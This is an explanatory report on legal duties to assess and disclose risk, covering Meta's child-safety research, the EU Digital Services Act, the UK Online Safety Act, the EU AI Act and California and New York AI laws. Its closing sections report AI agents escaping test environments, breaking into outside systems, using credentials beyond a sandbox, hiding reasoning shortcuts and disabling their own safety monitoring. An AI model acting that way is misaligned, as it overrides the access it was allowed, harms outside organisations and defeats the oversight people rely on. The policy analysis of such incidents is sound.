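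The figure of 180 makes it unlikely that Meta stopped doing this research altogether. Meta gave no comparable number for earlier years, so it is unclear whether research increased or decreased. The figure also does not show what lawyers removed from the studies or which proposals they discouraged before anyone asked for approval.

Cost cutting could also have reduced the research. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 and another 10,000 the following March, including in departments unrelated to child safety. A researcher who lost a project in those months would have had trouble telling whether the budget or the lawyers had ended it. If legal risk was the main cause, the number of studies on legally sensitive subjects should have fallen much more than the number on ordinary ones, such as how people use the camera. Nobody outside Meta has published that comparison.

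The best evidence that Meta's lawyers were concerned about liability comes from a lawsuit by Washington, D.C. In October 2025 Yvonne Williams, a judge of the District's Superior Court, read messages between Meta's lawyers and researchers. She found that the lawyers had advised the researchers to "remove," "block," "button up" or "limit" parts of their work on harm to teenagers, specifically to reduce the company's potential liability. Attorney-client privilege would normally protect such advice, but Williams applied an exception for communications that further a crime or fraud, so the District could use the messages.

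Meta responded that these were routine and appropriate discussions between lawyers and their client, and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings. Williams was deciding only whether the District could obtain the messages, which required a preliminary showing of fraud. She did not rule that Meta had deceived consumers. The District later joined the August settlement.

Her ruling is stronger evidence than the whistleblowers' accounts because a judge read the messages herself. It supports the claim that the threat of lawsuits changed what researchers wrote, but gives less support to the claim that they did fewer studies. It also makes the usual legal advice less reliable. After the March verdicts, the lawyer and the consultant who wrote for Bloomberg Government urged companies to involve lawyers from the start of designing an algorithm, because any internal debate about a feature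 could become evidence. But if a company's lawyers tell researchers to remove bad results while the company assures the public that its product is safe, a court may let the other side read both the results and the advice.

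## Duties to assess risk: the Digital Services Act and the UK Online Safety Act

The European Union requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and the European Commission can fine them for doing it badly. No American law required Meta to run the surveys that the states later used against it.

This duty is part of the Digital Services Act, which also contains Europe's hosting rule. The duty covers only platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month, about a tenth of the population. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that in August 2026 the Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, which it treats as a search engine, to the list of covered services. Amazon and Zalando challenged their inclusion on the list in the EU's General Court, lost, and have appealed.

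### A year at a large platform

Suppose the video app now has 50 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission has put it on the list. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of its service. It must do so at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act lists four groups of these risks.

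| Group of risks | Example on a video app | Something the company could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Advertisements for investment scams | Share of advertising views that go to scams |
| Fundamental rights, including free expression, privacy and non-discrimination | Moderators wrongly remove lawful videos in Hungarian | Share of removals that were mistakes, by language |
| Civic debate, elections and public security | Fake accounts promote a candidate | Share of election-related views that fake accounts generate |
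| Gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being | Autoplay keeps teenagers awake | Viewing after midnight by age, matched with a survey about sleep |

The Act does not prescribe a metric for any of these risks, so the measurements are only suggestions. Lost sleep fits the last group even though no single video is illegal, so the company has to consider it. It could run the study its analysts proposed, or write two paragraphs about sleep and cite research on other apps. Article 34 does require it to weigh how severe and probable each risk is, and to consider the effects of its recommender system, moderation and advertising. It must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request, so it would be risky for a lawyer to advise researchers to report their findings only by phone.

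Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. For example, it might switch off the app's autoplay for teenagers at midnight. To show that this was effective, the company would need to compare late viewing, and ideally sleep, before and after the change.

An outside auditor checks every year whether the company has met its obligations. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but Article 37 of the Digital Services Act forbids fees that depend on the result and bars firms that have recently sold the company related services. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The auditor needs high but not absolute confidence that it has missed no errors or omissions. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following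 them.

Under Article 42, the company must publish its assessment, its safety measures and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report. It may black out confidential information and anything that could endanger security or harm users, but regulators receive the full text and the reasons for each redaction. The first platforms on the list completed their assessments around the end of August 2023, but the public could not read them until November 2024.

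Researchers can examine the same risks independently under Article 40. They can collect data that is already public on the platform, and since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data. According to Liesenfeld's *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA*, lawmakers hoped this access would produce evidence about possible threats to society and democracy. A university team could ask the video app for its logs of night-time viewing by age. But a company can object that it does not have the data, and researchers cannot order it to collect new data by, for example, surveying teenagers. They therefore depend partly on what the company has chosen to collect.

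The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. A poor risk assessment is itself a breach, so the Commission does not have to prove that autoplay caused a teenager's insomnia. Proof that the product injured a particular person, the hardest evidence to obtain in a lawsuit, therefore matters much less.

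### What the 2026 reports measure

The latest reports began to appear in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) compares filings from 12 services using a searchable library and an AI assistant. The search matches exact words, so it can miss a risk that a company describes in unusual terms.

One of the few large numbers Scott and Jahangir discuss comes from TikTok, which labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. They point out that it was unclear whether this covered all the AI-generated videos on the platform. Like a count of notices, the figure mostly measures the company's own activity. TikTok would have labelled nearly all such videos if users posted 80 million, but only about a tenth if they posted 750 million.

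Other companies described risks without indicating how many users they affected. Google added the risk that people would use AI when thinking about suicide, and noted growing signs of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Snapchat added the risks of children being recruited into crime and of children under 13 using the app.

A company can also present a risk as coming from outside its own service. X acknowledged that AI features make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but it mostly discussed images that people had made elsewhere and uploaded to the platform. The Commission was already investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of people without their consent.

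The audit of Pornhub was tougher. Pornhub refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Evidently an auditor can still fail a client whose fees it depends on. But Pornhub kept its policy after the first bad rating, and the auditor cannot force it to change.

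Most companies now also compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Meta reported that it had "fully integrated" the guidelines. Companies have more reason to study risks that their regulator has just written about than to report a harm that the Commission has not considered, even though the evidence of that harm might exist only in their own logs.

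### Whether the companies find what outsiders find

The European Board for Digital Services, which consists of national regulators, must publish an annual account of the most prominent and recurrent risks (Watolla, 2026). Watolla's *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* is a critical study of the first one. The Board completed its second report on 1 July (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). In it, the Board found that outsiders consistently identified risks that the platforms' own assessments had missed, according to *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026).

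Some of this is to be expected, since thousands of researchers, consumer groups and journalists will think of things that one compliance department does not. But companies hold far more data than any of their critics, so the result is still poor, and it suggests that the duty has produced assessments without making companies the best source of information about their own harms.

*From First to Second Iteration*, by Liberties and EPD, two European groups that campaign for civil liberties and democracy, compares the first two rounds of reports on elections and civic debate. It found that the second round mostly consolidated the first and showed little sign of learning. The groups want companies to examine how the design of their services contributes to the risks, and to publish measurable indicators so that outsiders can verify whether the countermeasures work. The study covers only one of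 the four groups of risk, and its sponsors favour stronger rules, but the Commission has since made similar complaints about shopping sites and scams.

### Fines for looking badly

In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, charging X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Pingen, in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X's terms barred researchers from collecting public posts with their own software, and that its official procedure for requesting data added further obstacles. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* attributes €40 million of the fine to this failure. The rest was for misleading blue check marks and an inadequate archive of advertisements. Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made it too hard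 for researchers to obtain public data.

Temu, a Chinese-owned shopping site, was the first company fined for a poor risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu itself. It seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products and did not properly examine whether Temu's recommendations and influencer programmes spread them further.

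To test Temu's estimate, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site. "A very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. The Commission did not publish the percentages with its announcement, and tests of selected chargers and toys are weak evidence of how common dangerous products are across the site. But the results were enough to contradict Temu's account, and customs and market surveillance authorities had found high failure rates in the same categories.

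The largest fine so far came on 20 July 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that AliExpress, another Chinese-owned marketplace, had failed both to assess and to reduce the risk of illegal products. *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* reports that AliExpress relied on a single quantitative indicator, which did not show how well its moderation stopped illegal products from appearing or returning in a similar form. A count of removed listings, for example, would have this weakness, because a seller who relisted the same fake handbag ten times would produce ten removals. AliExpress also failed to compare the number of its moderators realistically with their workload. The Commission's own tests found that the site had recommended or advertised many illegal products before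 taking them down.

AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said that it did not reflect a "sound risk management framework". The Commission treated the law's newness as a mitigating circumstance, so later offenders may face larger fines.

A regulator can buy products from both marketplaces and test them in a laboratory, but the video app's effect on sleep would be much harder to check from outside the company. The nearest case is the Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026, which concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok almost certainly had those figures. If the finding becomes final, ignoring data that a company already holds will be a breach, but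 it will remain unclear how far a company must go to collect new data.

The European Commission has provisionally called Meta's assessment of under-13s on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence of how many there were, according to Sarah K (2026) in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a post for the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, failing to estimate how many children are present can be part of the breach. The American children's privacy law creates the opposite incentive, because under it a company can benefit from not knowing a user's age.

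The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) refers to millions of scam advertisements that people in the EU saw billions of times. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged through its first four annual reports for Facebook and Instagram. The Commission believes Meta did not properly assess how severe and likely the scams were, or examine common tactics such as faked videos of celebrities recommending investments. Meta can still reply, and the Commission has not decided on a fine.

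Fined companies must also say how they will do better. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted Temu's plan on 26 October. In the plan, Temu promises a risk analysis specific to its platform and "reliable metrics" for whether its measures work. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. In November the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* added that Temu's measures against illegal products were inadequate, so a better risk analysis alone will not satisfy the regulator.

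Promises of this kind have failed before. In 2025 AliExpress made binding commitments to settle several other parts of its case, including one to give researchers access to public data, and the European Commission put a trustee in charge of monitoring them (*Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding*). Jahangir reports that the Commission later found the commitments lacked specific, measurable targets and ways for outsiders to verify them. The Commission also accepted X's plan, after clarifications, even though the Board had considered some of the plan's measures insufficient.

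### The British version

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 imposes a similar duty on far more companies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, estimates that the Act covers more than 100,000 services, including small forums.

| | EU Digital Services Act | UK Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess risks | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Most search engines and services where users share content, whatever their size |
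| What they assess | Four broad groups of systemic risk | Illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, content harmful to them |
| Outside audit | Every year | None by default, but Ofcom can order an expert's report |
| Publication | The report, with redactions | A summary, from the largest services only |
| Researchers' access to internal data | Yes | A 2025 law lets the government create it |
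| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

Services covered by the UK Online Safety Act had to finish their first assessments of illegal content by 16 March 2025. Each assessment must be "suitable and sufficient". In its guidance, Ofcom divides the most serious illegal content into 17 kinds, such as terrorism, fraud and child abuse, and asks companies to rate their risk for each. Companies should start with evidence they already have, including complaints and past incidents. Ofcom expects larger companies to also consider product tests, commissioned research and outside experts.

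The company must keep a written record of every assessment, including how it reached its conclusions. It therefore can't just mention a finding in a meeting, at least if the finding affects a rating. This duty probably doesn't cover the sleep study. The children's assessment must consider features that make children use a service more, and the Act gives automatic playback as an example, but the harm must be connected with content. Cookery videos that keep a teenager up until three are not harmful content under the Act.

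The UK Online Safety Act limits what a company can gain by overlooking a danger. If Ofcom finds that a company assessed its risks badly and missed a serious one, the regulator can order it to act as though it had identified that risk. But the Act also treats a company that follows Ofcom's codes of practice as having met its safety duties. Critics point out that, under this safe harbour, a company could discover a danger the codes do not address, record it properly and do nothing about it.

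Ofcom began collecting risk assessment records in March 2025 from large services and from small ones it considered risky. In June it opened investigations into the message board 4chan and seven file-sharing services, partly over missing assessments and unanswered requests. Several of the file-sharing services then blocked British visitors. In October Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for failing to hand over its assessment and information about its revenue. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that a British regulator had no authority over it.

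The first cases were against companies that had sent no document, because a regulator can easily prove that. These cases are little evidence of how well the companies that did reply had investigated their risks. Outsiders will also find this harder to judge in Britain than in the EU, because only Ofcom and the company see most of the British assessments.

### Whether the duty produces only paper

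A company can comply with a duty to write a report without learning anything. It would have a financial reason to do so if victims needed its study to prove their claims. In the economic analysis's hypothetical example, the firm's average cost in that situation was $1 million without the study and $4.2 million with it.

Now suppose a regulator has a 10% chance of catching the firm without an assessment and would fine it $40 million. Going without one then costs the firm an average of 1 + 0.1 × 40 = $5 million, so it will do the study. But suppose the firm can instead pay a consultant $100,000 for a superficial report that reveals nothing and halves the chance of a fine. Its average cost is then 1 + 0.1 + 0.05 × 40 = $3.1 million, which is less than the cost of either the real study or no assessment. The firm prefers the real study only if a superficial report carries more than about a 7.8%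 chance of a fine. How well a duty to assess works therefore depends on how well the regulator can tell a good study from a bad one.

Liberties and EPD think the present system risks becoming a "compliance-oriented model". When the Commission fined Temu, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that risk assessments "are not box-ticking exercises". The Temu and AliExpress decisions support her claim, because the Commission fined both companies for the content of assessments they had submitted. Yet these were the only fines for poor assessments in more than three years of annual reports. A company deciding in 2024 how much to spend on its assessment had no such fine to consider, which may help explain why some early reports were thin.

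Even a thin report can be useful once it is public or the regulator has it. Temu had to take a position on how often its customers came across illegal products, and testers could then show that the position was wrong. Outsiders have much less to test when a company says nothing about a risk or describes it too vaguely to be proved wrong.

The duty also gives companies a reason to understate what they find. If the video app reports that autoplay deprives 200,000 European teenagers of an hour of sleep a night, Article 35 requires it to take effective action, and the Commission will want to know next year whether the number has fallen. The company could instead report that some users may experience reduced sleep, which names the risk but leaves the company more discretion over how to respond. The Commission's complaints about missing metrics are aimed at vague statements like this.

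### Vague risks and lawful speech

Critics of the Digital Services Act worry that companies may hide lawful posts because they cannot tell what the European Commission expects. A phrase like "negative effects on civic discourse" has no agreed meaning. Most people who work on the Act consider disinformation a central systemic risk, although Article 34 never mentions the word, and a false statement about a vaccine or an election is often legal. In 2025, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee argued that the Act leads platforms to censor political speech even for Americans, since platforms tend to apply one set of rules worldwide.

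Defenders of the Act reply that it also requires companies to protect free expression, so a platform that deletes lawful posts on a large scale creates a systemic risk that it should report. The Act also lets users challenge removals, and it does not make lawful content illegal. The fines so far have concerned unsafe products, misleading check marks, advertising records and access for researchers, and none was for leaving a lawful opinion online.

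That record is reassuring but incomplete, because a company that removes posts to avoid an investigation will never appear in a list of fines. A platform could help to settle the argument by having a second team review a random sample of 1,000 posts that it had removed or hidden as harmful to civic debate. If the team found that 150 of them broke neither the law nor the platform's rules, the error rate would be 15%, and the company could publish it beside its figures for harmful posts. The error rate would still not reflect the effect of overly broad rules, because the team would count the removal of a lawful opinion as correct if the rules forbade it.

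The British government avoided some of this dispute by narrowing its law. An early version of the Online Safety Act would have made the largest platforms assess the risk to adults from legal but harmful content. Ministers dropped that duty in late 2022 after objections that it threatened free speech, but kept the corresponding duty for children. The change put less pressure on adults' speech, but it also gave companies less reason to measure how lawful content affects adults.

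### Assessments as evidence in private lawsuits

Claimants' lawyers can quote a published assessment. If it rates the risk of lost sleep as high, it would help a claimant show that the company could foresee that harm. An assessment that plays the risk down could be just as useful if the company's own data contradicted it, because claimants might use it as Tennessee used Meta's prevalence figures.

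Using a risk assessment in an ordinary claim is easier than suing over the assessment itself. Article 54 of the Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a breach of the Act, but a teenager suing over a poor assessment would have to prove that a better one would have led the company to change autoplay and that she would then have slept. American courts require much the same proof when a manufacturer fails to test. Peers notes that the case law has not yet clarified whether individuals, alongside the Commission, can enforce the Act against platforms in court. National courts have begun to deal with simpler duties. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users an easier way to keep a feed that does not rely on profiling.

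The EU's new product liability rules may give European claimants another route, because courts must presume that a product is defective if it has broken a mandatory safety rule. A claimant could argue that Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act are such rules for an app's design. The company would answer that the articles regulate how it manages risk across a whole service and don't set a safety standard for a product. The company's argument looks stronger for Article 34, which requires it to assess risks, than for Article 35, which requires it to reduce them, but no court has had the chance to decide.

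The redacted passages and supporting documents are more useful to a claimant than the public version. If an American plaintiff requests them in discovery, the company may object that European law treats them as confidential, but US judges weigh such objections case by case and can order disclosure.

British assessments are harder to obtain. The Online Safety Act gives users no right to damages for an inadequate one, and Ofcom generally may not disclose what it learns about a business without that business's consent. A claimant suing on other grounds could still ask the company for its assessment if it was relevant, and the Act requires the company to keep a written record of it.

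## AI laws and the tests they require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess risks, much as the Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms. The AI Act covers a narrower range of harms but sets out testing requirements in more detail. California has had a related law since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

### Article 55 and the code of practice

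Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the developer's four duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

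The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the Act. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

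Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can write and run code. It must first describe how the model could lead to cyber harm, such as a gang using it to shut down a hospital. It then runs model evaluations, which might include attacks on a simulated network, and open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted. It must also try to draw out the model's full ability, which can change the result greatly. If the model breaks into the network in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Reporting only the 10% would understate what an attacker who keeps trying could do.

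The developer next estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the risk with limits it has set, allows a safety margin, and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. By the release date it must normally send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report contains every evaluation result relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so the regulator can check some of the scoring itself. The developer must keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations for at least ten years.

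Under these rules, as under the Digital Services Act, a lawyer cannot safely advise researchers not to write down bad results. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue for documentation duties for this reason. They concede that the records could lead to new liability, but think a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information about the products it uses.

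The duty to record is stricter than the duty to investigate well. The code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what that is. A developer may express its risk estimate as a single word, such as "moderate". Two companies with identical test results could therefore report different levels of risk, and the AI Office would have no agreed method for deciding which was right.

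The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also demand access to a model for testing or have it withdrawn from the market. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers technical discussions with developers and will use its powers when those are not enough.

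### Harms outside the four named risks

The code mentions many other harms, including damage to public mental health, loss of privacy and discrimination. Signatories must consider these when they list possible risks, but they then decide which ones are systemic. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Digital Services Act uses the same term without that condition.

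A developer can argue that some harms are not specific to advanced capabilities and leave them out of its assessment. A chatbot may keep teenagers awake or make lonely people dependent on it, and lawsuits blame chatbots for suicides and self-harm, but a much weaker model could cause the same harms. The AI Office could reply that a more capable model is better at holding a user's attention. The code does treat a capacity to persuade or manipulate as a possible source of systemic risk, but it does not require a test for dependence.

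Other laws fill part of the gap. The Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to assess ChatGPT's effects on minors and mental well-being, but it does not require this of developers whose chatbots are not on the European Commission's list.

The AI Act covers discrimination in hiring separately, under its rules for "high-risk" systems. Kierans and colleagues explain that a tool that ranks job candidates is high-risk because of its use, whereas systemic risk comes from what the underlying model can do. The high-risk rules have been postponed until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Until then, the Act gives the makers of hiring tools little reason to look for bias.

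Casper and colleagues suggest that developers also neglect some harms because those harms are hard to measure. Researchers can easily catch a model insulting an ethnic group, but even models trained not to do so still describe groups in subtly different ways, which is harder to detect. A review that Casper and colleagues cite found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability. A legal duty to run "appropriate" tests does little to address harms that have no good test.

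### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reprints, covers only catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

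A chatbot that contributed to 200 separate deaths would not meet this definition, because no single incident would have killed more than 50 people. An agent that stole $900 million in one night would not meet it either. A company that measured only the harms SB 53 defines as catastrophic could therefore overlook most of the harm that people have so far blamed on AI models.

California's SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally,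 which the public cannot obtain under the state's records law.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature's original bill had set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how amendments in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law. The final version largely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

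| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What developers must assess | Four named risks, and others they judge systemic | Catastrophic risk, by their own methods | Largely the same as California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
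| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |

The New York deadline comes from The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), a machine-written article, and the penalty from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

President Trump wants to replace such state laws with a single light national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that he signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to legislate. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. The law was still binding in September 2026, when Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*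 (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, compared it with the European rules.

The deadlines have the same weakness as the American duty to report product hazards. California's 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident, and Europe's deadlines start only when the developer learns that its model was involved. The European code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to monitor their models after release and to check police reports, news coverage and social media for incidents. California's SB 53 requires only that a large developer describe how it identifies incidents.

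### Whether punishing false statements makes developers say less

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safest to say nothing about that risk.

Suppose a developer finds that its model gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen in 8 of 100 trials. The developer must summarise this result in the report it publishes at release, and it can't lawfully claim that the model gives no such help. The ban on false statements is therefore more likely to discourage optional reassurance, such as a blog post calling the model safe, than the disclosures the law requires, and the public would lose little without such posts.

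The exception for reasonable statements also gives developers a reason to test. A company that called its model safe without checking might be sincere, but it would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable. A recklessness standard gives developers less reason to test, because ignorance is a stronger defence under it.

Another clause creates a more serious pressure towards vagueness by penalising a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. A company that promises two independent reviews before each release breaks the law if it does only one, but a violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only "appropriate external review". Private lawsuits may add to this pressure. Kierans and colleagues point out that voluntary standards can influence what American courts consider reasonable care, and cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent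 for not carrying a working radio, although few tugs had one. They believe good documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability. That is plausible for a company that keeps its promises, but a detailed framework also makes broken promises easier to prove.

The fines are probably too small to silence anyone. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and only California's attorney general can sue for it.

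Developers have continued to publish unflattering results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. SB 53 accepts these cards as a way of complying. For example, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened test environment, Anthropic's model used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model. If the test was part of Anthropic's assessment of catastrophic risk, SB 53 required Anthropic to summarize it, though not necessarily to publish the percentages.

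Google went further in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) by describing a mistake in a training run. It had accidentally penalised a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. SB 53 probably did not require Google to publish this. The example suggests that the ban on false statements has not stopped developers from admitting problems, though readers cannot see what developers chose to leave out.

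European law does more about developers who stay silent, because the AI Office can ask questions that they must answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete answer as well as a misleading one. A Californian developer can avoid misleading anyone by not mentioning a subject, but that will not work in Europe once the regulator has asked about it.

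### Which incidents developers had to report

In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. These incidents showed how much the law leaves to developers. Under the European code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved.

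But the law may not have applied. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu calls this a structural gap, since a developer can lose control of a model it has never released. The code is broader, and its signatories manage risk and report incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. OpenAI signed the code, so it may have promised more than the Act requires. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers still disagree about how far the Act reaches.

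OpenAI was inconsistent in reporting incidents. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) discusses one report that OpenAI sent to the Commission. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv adds that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

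California's law would not have covered most break-ins of this kind. When nobody is hurt and no catastrophe follows, an incident counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an agent got out through an ordinary software flaw without deceiving anyone, the incident would probably not count.

The AI Office responded by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that more than 30 developers received one. The AI Office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the break-ins insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement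 test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed more to the public than either law required. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 published cases of OpenAI's agents misbehaving as of 16 October, most of them from May or June. A June breach involved an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

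| Disclosure | Did the European or Californian AI law require it? |
|---|---|
| Summary of tests for catastrophic risk when a large developer releases a model | Yes, in California |
| Detailed evaluation results for the AI Office | Yes, for developers that follow the code |
| Report to the AI Office on an unreleased model's break-in | Disputed |
| OpenAI's publication of 19 cases | No |
| Telling Australia about the Medicare breach | No |

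Neither law makes a developer publish its incident reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. Developers report to the AI Office and national authorities in the EU, and to a state emergency office in California. OpenAI could therefore have met every deadline in both places without telling Australia, whose data portal its agent had entered.

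OpenAI disclosed the 19 cases even though each one could help someone suing it, which is evidence against a simple version of the claim that liability keeps companies from disclosing harm. Bot Mutiny lists a lawsuit over Hugging Face among the consequences. But a company gains less by staying silent when an outside victim might discover the break-in. Incidents visible only in the developer's own logs are a better test, and OpenAI has disclosed some of those too. In October it described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

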